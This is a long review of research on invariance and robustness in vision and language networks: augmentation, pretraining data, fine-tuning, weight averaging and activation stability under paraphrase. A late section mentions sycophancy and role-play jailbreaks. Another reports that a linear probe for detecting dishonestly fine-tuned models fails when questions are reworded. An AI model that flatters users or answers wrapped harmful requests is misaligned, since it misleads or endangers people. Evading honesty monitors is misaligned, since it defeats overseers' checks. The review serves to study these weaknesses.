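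In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020), an earlier version of *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues tested this by training networks on some classes both transformed and untransformed, and on the rest only untransformed. They then tested the networks on transformed pictures from both groups. One network learned to recognise 388 people's faces under 12 transformations, and another learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes under four. The team trained many versions, each with a different number of transformed classes.

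They also measured the invariance of single activations in the layer before the classifier. If f(x) is an activation's value for a picture x and f(t(x)) its value for the transformed copy, the score for that picture is

1 − |f(t(x)) − f(x)| / (f(t(x)) + f(x)).

The score is 1 if the transformation leaves the activation unchanged and 0 if it switches the activation off completely. A drop from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 0.67. The researchers averaged the score only over pictures to which the activation responds. They set the threshold for a response by checking that switching off all weaker activations lowered accuracy by at most about 1%.

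As more classes were transformed, the invariance scores and the accuracy on the remaining classes rose. The scores were nearly the same for transformed and untransformed classes, except when very few had been transformed. One would expect this if the network had learned a general invariance, such as to blur, and applied it to faces it had never seen blurred.

When few classes were transformed in training, networks were nearly perfect on those classes and poor on the others. They used the transformation as a clue, and tended to label any blurred face as one of the people they had seen blurred. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected the same of networks that had seen only half of their object classes in varied poses. Networks could be robust on the transformed classes without being invariant, and across networks only accuracy on the other classes was related to the invariance scores.

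Geometric transformations gave the weakest results. When the team rotated the faces by 90 or 180 degrees, transforming more classes raised accuracy on the remaining classes by only a few points. A network that had seen every face rotated recognised rotated faces well without having learned much invariance to rotation, which is direct evidence against the idea that robustness always requires invariance. Zaidi and colleagues do not explain how such networks do this. For blur, noise and other changes that keep every part of the face in place, they conclude that invariance drives robustness on the remaining classes. The experiment supports this conclusion less firmly, because transforming more classes could have raised both invariance and robustness, and the team did not vary invariance on its own.

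Shifts behaved like rotations in this respect. In training, Biscione and Bowers let 25 of the 26 letters appear anywhere on the canvas and kept the remaining letter in the upper right corner. The network never recognised that letter anywhere else. In another test, they divided the canvas into nine regions and confined two different letters to each. The network saw letters everywhere, but each letter moved only within its own region, and again the network learned no general invariance.

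This looks hard to reconcile with the 0.83 above, where invariance learned on one dataset carried over to others. The difference is probably whether position predicts the class. When every class appears everywhere, position is uninformative and the network learns to ignore it, but when one letter appears only in a corner, position helps identify that letter. Training then encourages the network to keep it, as with the pasted objects that matched the photograph's class. More varied pretraining data can therefore be expected to teach an invariance only if the variation is spread across the classes. Web photographs often fail this condition, since huskies appear mostly on snow and fish mostly in water.

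### Extra pictures or enforced invariance

Augmentation gives a network more pictures to learn from. In methods such as DINOv2, it also trains the network to represent differently altered copies of a picture alike. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab et al., 2024) separated these effects by training DINOv2 both in the usual way and with a "shared" scheme, in which all views of a picture get the same recolouring and blur. Under the shared scheme, the network still sees many altered pictures but isn't trained to ignore the recolouring and blur. Two further versions only cropped the pictures, with or without resizing. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 142 million pictures.

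With a linear probe on ImageNet, both the usual and the shared augmentation scheme scored well over 80% for every training set, and the usual one did somewhat better. A network trained on ImageNet-22k with cropping alone reached 84.0% on ImageNet and 74.8% on the re-collected ImageNet test set. On tasks from unfamiliar fields, such as satellite images and chest X-rays, networks trained with fewer augmentations mostly did a little better. Traffic signs were an exception, with accuracy falling from 80.3% to 76.3% when cropping and resizing were the only augmentations. The researchers conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the dataset, and that enforcing invariance is secondary.

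Their measurements weaken the second half of this conclusion. They compared 16 altered views of each of 100 pictures, and the average cosine similarity was 0.69 under the usual scheme and 0.64 under the shared one. On a scale that accounts for unrelated pictures, the scores were 2.69 and 2.62. The features were almost as invariant under the shared scheme, even though it removed the explicit pressure towards invariance. So the experiment shows that a network can do well without a loss that explicitly encourages these invariances, but it doesn't show how well the network would do without the invariances themselves.

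Invariance also grows with training data in smaller experiments. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), two-layer networks were trained on handwritten digits with augmentation, and their outputs varied less across transformed copies of a digit when the training set had more digits. The invariance was harder to learn for networks with more weights, and large pretraining runs usually increase network size along with data. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on 3D shapes became more invariant to rotation as the number of rotated copies increased.

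### What in the pretraining data raises robustness

Unlike the experiments so far, which start from invariance, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) starts from robustness and asks which properties of the pretraining data produce it. They pretrained networks of several designs on altered versions of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They then fine-tuned each network on iWildCam, about 130,000 pictures of 182 animal species from automatic cameras in the wild. They chose iWildCam because earlier work had found that pretraining on ImageNet made a large difference there. They tested each network on pictures from the same cameras on other days and on pictures from new cameras in new places, then plotted one score against the other to measure the effective robustness of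 each kind of pretraining.

The amount of data mattered most. Robustness fell steadily as the researchers cut the pretraining set from the full ImageNet to 5,000 images, at which point pretrained networks were no more robust than those without pretraining. But 25,000 images, a fifth of the number used in fine-tuning, were enough for a clear gain. All pretraining runs lasted 90 passes over the data, so a smaller set also meant less training. Djolonga and colleagues varied dataset size and training length separately and still found that more images helped, so training length is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

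Label detail also affected robustness, though less. Merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 broader ones reduced robustness slightly. Merging them further into 37 made no additional difference, but merging them into 17 reduced robustness again. Networks pretrained on only five classes were still much more robust than those without pretraining.

Several things that one might expect to matter did not:

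- Pretraining on the 600 ImageNet classes of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on the 400 classes of animals, although the task was to recognise animals. Only about 1% of the pictures in a sample with multiple labels contained both.
- With 60,000 pictures in total, four times as many classes worked as well as four times as many pictures per class. The same held with 300,000.
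- Drawing each broad class from 4 narrower ones instead of 12 changed nothing, as long as the number of pictures stayed the same.
- ImageNet and iNaturalist were about equally good at the same size.

Pretraining on synthetic images also improved robustness. Fractal images helped somewhat, but clearly less than photographs. Images generated by Stable Diffusion matched photographs at 150,000 images and fell slightly behind at 1.2 million, perhaps because their objects were more centred and their scenes less cluttered.

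Studies use "diversity" to mean different things, which may explain why the finding that it hardly mattered seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, who credited more diverse data with improving robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the number of classes and subclasses, though even a thousand photographs of terriers vary in pose, light and background. Speicher and colleagues varied the transformations, and they advise people who build pretraining sets to focus more on varied views of objects than on adding objects. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that a diverse set of classes helps a network learn useful invariances, but they didn't measure invariance, so their results can't confirm this.

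The results also do not hold for every shift. On iWildCam, CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million images had no more effective robustness than networks pretrained on ImageNet, despite training on hundreds of times more data. In a separate test on images in six styles, such as sketches and infographics, pretraining on ImageNet made no clear difference to effective robustness for most pairs of styles. It improved effective robustness for the shift from infographics to sketches, but merging the labels into 232 classes removed the whole gain.

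More varied pretraining did help in an experiment outside photography. *Walrus* (2025) describes a model of the motion of fluids and other continuous materials, and compares half-size versions pretrained with and without steps that made the training simulations more varied, such as treating two-dimensional simulations as three-dimensional. The version pretrained on more varied simulations did worse on the pretraining tasks but better on new ones.

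Direct comparisons of invariance with and without pretraining are rarer. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained the same vision transformer on photographs of celebrities with and without pretraining, and plotted the features in two dimensions. The pretrained network's features looked less dependent on irrelevant attributes such as hair colour, but this is a visual impression without a numerical score. In contrast, Kvinge and colleagues measured invariance to rotation and found that ImageNet pretraining left features less invariant.

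### Training for invariance across hospitals

If pretraining doesn't reliably produce the invariance a task needs, one can train for it directly. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, did so with patient records from four hospital systems. Hospitals differ in which tests they order and how they document care, and a network can learn these habits as if they were signs of illness. Zhang and Li trained networks on three of the systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and sudden deterioration within 48 hours, and tested them on the fourth.

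Their objective adds two terms to the usual prediction loss L:

L + γR − λH.

H is the error of a second classifier that predicts a patient's hospital from the representation. Training lowers the whole sum, so subtracting H pushes the network to make that classifier fail. R measures how much the best linear predictor of the outcome differs between hospitals, and γ and λ set the weights of the two terms.

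The compared networks had the same encoder and about 40 million weights each. One was trained only with the ordinary prediction loss, another first learned to fill in hidden parts of patient records, and a third had contrastive pretraining. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

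| Training | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, new hospital | Accuracy at identifying the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.812 | 78.4% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.858 | 0.806 | not reported |
| Prediction loss only | 0.865 | 0.819 | 72.1% |
| Prediction loss with invariance terms | 0.867 | 0.842 | 39.7% |

The invariance terms raised the AUROC at the new hospital by 2.3 points without lowering it at the others. Removing either term left only about half of the gain or slightly more (0.831 without the hospital classifier, 0.834 without R). Masked pretraining gave no advantage at the new hospital, although it used more records. The hospital was also easiest to identify from its representation, as expected of a network that had learned to reconstruct each hospital's records.

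The evidence for the invariance objective is stronger than the evidence against pretraining. Zhang and Li did not vary the amount of pretraining, and the 0.7-point difference between masked pretraining and no pretraining is too small to mean much with a single test hospital and no margins of error. The representation still held some information about the hospital, since 39.7% is more than guessing among three or four hospitals would give.

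An invariance objective doesn't remove the need for varied data either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested invariance methods on tasks with a misleading clue, such as a digit's colour. With 500 training examples, a method that penalises differences between environments did 10 points worse than removing the colour by hand, and the gap shrank with 2,000 examples. Invariance methods also did badly when the training environments were too alike, and improved as the environments differed more. In the hospital example, training on three hospitals can only teach a network to ignore habits that differ among those three, and a fourth may have others.

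## What fine-tuning does to the invariance and robustness gained in pretraining

Many of the experiments above froze the pretrained features and trained only a new last layer. In practice, people often train the whole network because this usually gives higher accuracy on their own task, but the extra training can remove the invariance and robustness gained in pretraining. For example, if a network's pretrained features barely change when a picture is tilted, but a few hours of training on photos of upright pets remove that property, then it is of little use to people who use the fine-tuned network.

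### Effective robustness rises, then fades

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, after every pass over the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and tested their robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. They also took Big Transfer (BiT) networks of three sizes, pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

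The effective robustness of pretrained networks rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then declined, while networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount. By the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained networks had lost it on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 but kept some on artistic renditions and on ObjectNet's oddly posed objects. The researchers don't know why the last two datasets differ from the others.

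At their peak, the best networks had as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, which isn't trained on the task and picks the class whose name, written as a caption, best matches the picture. At its peak, one BiT network also correctly labelled 237 of the ImageNet pictures that every standard model in the comparison got wrong, about 10% of them.

Effective robustness can disappear even when accuracy on shifted data doesn't fall. In these experiments, accuracy on ordinary and shifted pictures rose together. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts about 63% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a network that scores 75% on ImageNet, and about 75% for one that scores 85%. Suppose a network scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNet-V2 halfway through fine-tuning, then 85% and 75% at the end. Its effective robustness has dropped from about 3 points to about zero, although its accuracy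 on ImageNet-V2 has risen by 9 points.

Another definition can reverse the trend. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, divides accuracy on shifted data by ordinary accuracy, a ratio that is 0.88 at both points in the example. Ponnock trained small vision transformers to copy the attention patterns of a pretrained teacher. These patterns determine how much each image patch draws on the others. Networks that trained longer had higher ratios (r = 0.978), but the same networks showed a decline under the usual definition.

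The peak that Andreassen and colleagues observed rose with the number of JFT images used in pretraining, up to about 32 million. They suspect that it levelled off there because every network had the same number of pretraining steps. Larger networks mostly peaked higher. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images also raised the peak, but those networks ended with lower ordinary accuracy. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k peaked about a point lower if they were trained on ImageNet before CIFAR-10.

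None of the methods tried during fine-tuning preserved the gain in effective robustness. One mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data so that the network would not forget them. As a ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without this mixing and to 63% with it, but the mixing did not help it retain more effective robustness. Reusing the pretrained classifier and gradually dropping the easy examples didn't help either.

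The researchers trained only the last layer of the pretrained BiT networks, so the features and their invariance stayed the same while effective robustness rose and fell. A loss of invariance therefore can't explain the fall, at least for BiT. The six other networks showed much the same curve whether the researchers trained the whole network or only the last layer. Evidently, a new classifier can lose effective robustness through the way it uses unchanged features.

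### Which invariances a network keeps

When the whole network trains, its features change too. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, by Gabriele Merlin and three co-authors, tracks this change with STIR, which tests whether a target network shares the invariances of a reference network. For each layer, the paper defines

forgetting = 1 − STIR(fine-tuned | pretrained)

learning = 1 − STIR(pretrained | fine-tuned),

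where the network after the bar is the reference. Forgetting is high if changes to the input that left the pretrained layer unmoved now move the fine-tuned one. Learning is high if the fine-tuned layer disregards changes that used to move it.

Merlin and colleagues took a 12-layer vision transformer pretrained to classify ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for either classification or reconstruction. For classification, the scores for forgotten and new invariances were both moderate in the earliest layers, fell until about layer 5, then rose slightly above their starting values. CKA, which compares the pretrained and fine-tuned networks' representations on ordinary images, showed almost no change in the early layers, although those layers' invariances had changed. Reconstruction required more new invariances than classification in every layer, and forgetting began to rise at layer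 3 instead of layer 5.

The pretraining data also mattered. A network pretrained on ImageNet forgot and learned less than one pretrained on CIFAR-100, even in layers 7 to 12, which suggests that more of its invariances were useful for CIFAR-10. Both pretrained networks changed much less in their early layers than a network trained from scratch. This is weak evidence for pretraining, because the network trained from scratch started with random weights, and any training would probably overwrite the invariances of such a network.

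Fine-tuning moved some invariances to other layers. When the researchers compared each pretrained layer with every fine-tuned layer, the invariances of pretrained layers 6 to 12 best matched those of fine-tuned layers 4 to 8. They suggest that this frees the last layers to learn what the new task requires. In the reconstruction task, some invariances of the first two layers also moved deeper, perhaps because reconstructing an image depends on fine detail throughout the network.

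Accuracy on heavily corrupted images peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. The network was most robust to heavy corruption at about the time its later layers had moved furthest from their pretrained invariances. This doesn't fit the idea that preserving those invariances keeps a network robust. Many of them may not be worth preserving, since people share few of the invariances in the late layers of standard networks.

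Merlin and colleagues also found that accuracy on corrupted pictures was higher when forgetting varied more between layers, with a correlation of 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. They propose using this variation to decide when to stop training. The correlations come from successive epochs of a single training run, so the observations are not independent. Other runs with stochastic gradient descent showed a similar pattern, but runs with the Adam optimiser did not.

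*Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025) uses "invariance" in a different sense, to mean the similarity between a network's representations before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning lowered this similarity, but adding a constraint largely preserved it. However, a network that was highly sensitive to tilting before fine-tuning can keep exactly the same representations and still be highly sensitive to it.

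### How much data it takes to replace an invariance

In their main experiments, Speicher and colleagues found that networks pretrained with the target task's transformations did far better than networks pretrained with mismatched ones. In an appendix, they tested whether full fine-tuning removes this difference. After training the new last layer, they trained the whole network for another 50 epochs on a small or a larger sample of the target task.

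With 200 pictures, fewer than seven for each of the 30 classes, the matched networks still did significantly better than the mismatched ones. With 2,000 pictures the gap shrank, but the matched networks did at least as well in every comparison. The team repeated the test on transformed CIFAR pictures, using 1% and 10% of the training data, and again found that mismatched networks adapted better with more data. They explain that fine-tuning on a larger sample begins to resemble training from scratch.

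Invariances from pretraining thus matter most when the new task has little data. But the fine-tuning pictures in this experiment showed the same transformations as the test pictures, so the mismatched networks could learn the missing invariances. If a network is fine-tuned on clear photographs and then used on foggy ones, more clear photographs would not teach it to disregard fog, so the invariance from pretraining may matter even with a large sample.

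### Training only part of the network

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared different amounts of fine-tuning in simulated robots. They used DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it learns by trial and reward. It also learns to predict its surroundings and practises on those predictions. They replaced its image encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP and either froze the new encoder, trained the last quarter of its layers, or trained all of it. The baseline was a small convolutional network trained from scratch.

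One task was to pick up an object with a robot arm, and the other was to drive a car along a motorway. The "hard" shifts changed something that had stayed constant in training, such as the wood of the table or the weather. On the new table, the baseline and the fully fine-tuned encoders failed, with the baseline doing worse than random actions, while the partly tuned DINOv2 lost 28% of its score. On the road at night, in fog and rain, the baseline lost 87% of its score, the frozen DINOv2 lost 33%, and the fully fine-tuned encoders collapsed.

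The researchers then plotted the system's representations of normal and shifted scenes in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped when the encoder was frozen and separated more as more of it was trained. Features from fully tuned encoders also did very badly at classifying ImageNet pictures, which shows how much the encoders had lost from pretraining. Across the encoders, ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance under the hardest shift (0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the arm).

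More invariance did not always mean better performance, however. In three of the four combinations of encoder and task, the partly tuned encoder beat the frozen one under the hardest shift. Jones and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a partly tuned encoder forgets some of its pretraining but fits the task better. The evidence that invariance fades with fine-tuning is also fairly weak. It consists of two-dimensional plots without a score, and the plotted representations come from a later part of DreamerV3 that learned from the task even when the encoder was frozen. Each configuration had only three training runs.

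### Training the last layer first

Kumar and colleagues explain how fine-tuning can damage good features, using a linear network that can be analysed exactly. For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by a number v. The only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0), whose answer is 1.

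Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and sets v to 1, so the network is right for every input. Fine-tuning starts with v at 0, for example, and adjusts v and the feature together. The weight on x₂ never changes, because x₂ is 0 in the training data and the weight therefore has no effect on the error. With very small training steps, the weight on x₁ changes to about 1.27 and v to about 0.79, and their product is 1. The network now fits the training example but outputs 0.79 for the input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1.

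Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data but not those of other inputs, and a single last layer can't fit both. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because v only approaches 0.79 from below. They prove that if the pretrained features are good enough and shifted inputs vary in directions the training data doesn't, fine-tuning does worse than probing on shifted inputs throughout training. On data like the training data, fine-tuning does better when the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

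Their remedy is to train the last layer on frozen features and only then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v reaches 1 while the feature is frozen, so the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. They prove that this works for perfect features and test it on real networks with ten distribution shifts. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
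|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for probing, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose when to stop. They also measured how far the features moved on one set of animal pictures. Fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on ordinary pictures and 0.0167 on shifted ones, and probing first reduced both distances by a factor of nearly 20. The features moved more on ordinary pictures, as predicted, but the difference was small, so distortion may not explain the whole loss in accuracy.

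Plain fine-tuning beat probing on two of the ten shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. These closely imitate the original test sets, and they are also the sets on which effective robustness vanished in the experiments by Andreassen and colleagues. Fine-tuning did much worse than probing when the images differed more from the originals. On artistic renditions, for example, a fine-tuned CLIP model scored 52.4%, while a linear probe scored 70.6%.

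### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy that requires no extra training. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the pretrained network and θ₁ for those after fine-tuning, the method, WiSE-FT, uses the weights

(1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

where α lies between 0 and 1. They recommend 0.5, a plain average, when there is no better information. The table gives the accuracy of their main CLIP model in percent, with the average over five shifted test sets in the last column.

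| Version of the model | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| New last layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Training only the last layer, which left the features unchanged, raised ImageNet accuracy by almost nine points but did not improve accuracy on the shifted sets. Training the whole network lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by another four points. The averaged model was more accurate than either of the models it was averaged from, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets.

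When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on images under distribution shift and the fine-tuned model on ordinary images, so each tended to have more influence on the average where it was more accurate. It is harder to explain why averaging also works when the whole network is fine-tuned, because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a useless network. They suggest it works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line to θ₁.

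Averaging also makes fine-tuning less sensitive to its settings. Without it, two learning rates that gave nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (0.3 points apart) could differ by up to 8 points on shifted data. Someone with only ordinary test images can't see this difference. The method needs a pretrained network that can already attempt the task. Wortsman and colleagues tested it only on image classification, but *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has since applied it to a language model, Gemma-2-2B, where it combined the varied answers of an early checkpoint with the accuracy of a later one.

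### Newer models and smaller datasets

Plain fine-tuning still reduces robustness. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports severe drops in performance on shifted data and in zero-shot use, and proposes to limit them by preserving the geometry of the pretrained representations. In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026), fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on shifted data from 47.2% to about 41.3%. Averaging two fine-tuned versions recovered a little of this loss. On ImageNet-A, for example, the averaged model scored 26.0%, compared with at most 25.0% for either version alone, while a method that also pulls the weights back towards the pretrained ones scored 32.4%.

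Other studies found limits to both remedies. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that training the last layer first was generally ineffective for vision transformers such as DINOv2. Its target tasks had little data, and training every layer often lowered accuracy, whereas the datasets of Kumar and colleagues had at least 20,000 pictures. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT helped every method tested on DomainNet, which has pictures in several styles. On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, where zero-shot CLIP does badly, the methods worked better without WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues had found a gain of 6.2 points on iWildCam, also from a weak zero-shot model, so it remains unclear when averaging fails.

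There is little evidence about these two remedies on the latest encoders. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) still uses WiSE-FT as a baseline, but on an original CLIP model and with figures copied from the 2021 paper. One test on a newer encoder supports limiting how much of the network changes. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapted DINOv3 to detect manipulated images, either by training all the weights or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. With plenty of training data, full fine-tuning scored only 2.1 points below LoRA on F1 (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100), but its score collapsed when data was scarce. The LoRA versions were also more robust to perturbed images.

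More pretraining can leave a network less robust after fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a network on each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and tested it on the other seven. Before fine-tuning, the vision transformer pretrained on LAION-2B, about 2 billion captioned web images, averaged 61.5% accuracy across the eight sets. One pretrained on ImageNet-21k with strong augmentation averaged 57.8%, and one pretrained only on ImageNet averaged 42.7%.

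After fine-tuning on the small sets, the LAION-2B network had lost more accuracy and ended up below networks with less pretraining data. This collapse also appeared in a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million images, but not in one pretrained on 100 million. Networks pretrained on labels didn't show it either, so the pretraining objective seems to matter as well as the amount of data. Fine-tuning improved the network with the least pretraining by 1.3 points on average, by 2.3 when the last layer was trained first, and by 3.6 with WiSE-FT. For the LAION-2B models, freezing the features and training only the last layer worked best.

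## Invariance of activations in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes a change to every list, partly by drawing on earlier tokens through attention, and adds it to the list. The list after a given layer is that layer's representation of the token. Researchers often represent a whole prompt by the list at the last token, because it draws on all the earlier tokens and the model uses it to predict the next one.

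The transformations are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing a question, adding an opinion ("I think the answer is B"), or wrapping a request in a role-play story. Each change can cause a failure. A sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong, and a jailbreak wraps a harmful request so that the model answers it when it would normally refuse. If the activations were invariant to these changes, the model would process the question or request the same way with or without them.

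### When two prompts mean the same

Rotating an image by ten degrees is an exact operation on its pixels, but a person or another model has to write a paraphrase and judge whether it keeps the original meaning. The set T of transformations therefore depends on the writer and the judge.

Rewording a prompt can change its meaning, which makes invariance hard to measure. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied prompts that ask a language model to grade answers, using four rewordings written by Claude 3 Opus. An automatic similarity score averaged 0.93 across pairs of prompts, and three language models rated the pairs 79% to 84% similar. Human annotators, who judged whether two prompts set the same task, gave an average of 76 out of 100. The verdicts nevertheless agreed poorly across wordings. This is a failure of invariance if the prompts were equivalent, but if they were not, some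 of the disagreement may be legitimate. Paraphrases can be less reliable outside English. In *PTEB* (2025), human raters judged machine-written paraphrases, and only 70% of the pairs in Hausa and 84% in Swahili and French met the threshold for similarity.

Adding "I think the answer is B" to a prompt does not change the question, but the user may know something about the answer. Whether a model should ignore the remark depends on how reliable the user is, which nobody can judge from the remark alone.

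### How stable the activations are

*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) defines a network as invariant to paraphrase if it gives prompts with the same meaning nearly the same representation and prompts with different meanings clearly different ones. The second condition rules out a network that gives every prompt the same representation.

They built 1,400 groups of sentences. One group starts from "What is the official language of France?" and adds 20 paraphrases, ten questions on a related subject (such as France's currency) and ten unrelated ones (such as the longest river in South America). For each group and layer, they recorded how the activations varied under paraphrase, in a matrix S_p, and under a change of meaning, in a matrix S_c. They then looked for the directions v with the largest values of

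vᵀS_c v / vᵀS_p v.

Along such a direction, the activations change a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does. The ratio of the first change to the second is roughly the inverse of the sensitivity ratio, computed for one direction at a time.

To test whether these directions matter, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that lies along them with the corresponding part from another sentence, in nine models with 4 to 16 billion weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the resulting next-word predictions was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning within the same group, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it came from another group.

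Part of each model's activations depends on meaning but hardly on wording. This doesn't show that the activations as a whole are invariant, because the method searched for the most stable directions. Swapping the remaining part also noticeably changed the predictions, even between paraphrases. Each group had its own directions, and all the sentences were synthetic.

The separation between meaning and wording was strongest in the middle and later layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found a similar pattern with reworded instructions. In one test, an instruction and its paraphrases changed the activations in similar ways in all but the earliest layers, and in another test this held mainly in the deeper layers.

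Final answers can also look stable when a request is reworded. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected answers from 42 models to 30 requests and their paraphrases. Answers to different wordings had an average similarity of 0.781, only slightly below the 0.821 for repeated answers to a single wording. But average similarity can hide errors. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B the same counting task in five wordings. The right answer was 10, but the model answered 14 for one wording, 8 for two and 10 for the other two.

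The researchers also read off the number that the activations favoured just before layer 26. It was 10 both for the wording that produced 14 and for one that produced the right answer. Two prompts can therefore have the same favoured number at this point in the model and still get different answers.

### A probe that failed on reworded questions

Linear probes could help detect dishonest models, but only if they keep working when someone rewords a question. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested this on five models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights. Each model had an "honest" version, fine-tuned on correct answers, and a "dishonest" one, fine-tuned on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe told the activations of the two versions apart with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 (guessing scores 0.5) on questions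 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions by substituting words, restructuring sentences, and translating the questions into another language and back. The AUROC of the honesty direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and kind of rewording. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface wording of the questions.

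That is probably not the whole explanation. The probes also scored 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that differ from the TruthfulQA questions far more than paraphrases do. A direction tied to the wording of the training questions should have failed there too, so some other difference between the two tests may account for part of the drop.

It is also uncertain how much the direction has to do with honesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two control versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly too. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a detectable trace in the activations whatever the data. This trace was nearly orthogonal to the honesty direction, which suggests that the two are mostly separate. Zolfaghari also added the honesty direction to a model's activations while it answered, but found no reliable evidence that the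 direction influences the answers.

### Training against bad paraphrases

If paraphrases get poor answers because they move a model's activations far from those of the original request, training the model to withstand such shifts should help. Fu and Barez (2025) first checked this premise in *Same Question, Different Words*. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 had written and people had checked, and another model scored the answers. They compared the activations of the last token after layer 20 of 40. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to lie unusually far from the original request, and its distance had a weak rank correlation (0.36) with the loss in quality.

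Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, simulates bad paraphrases inside the network. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find the largest change δ to the activations of one layer that alters the model's loss on the desired answer by no more than a small margin ε.
2. With δ fixed, train the weights to produce the desired answer despite it.

The margin ε stands in for "same meaning", on the assumption that a true paraphrase barely changes how likely the right answer is.

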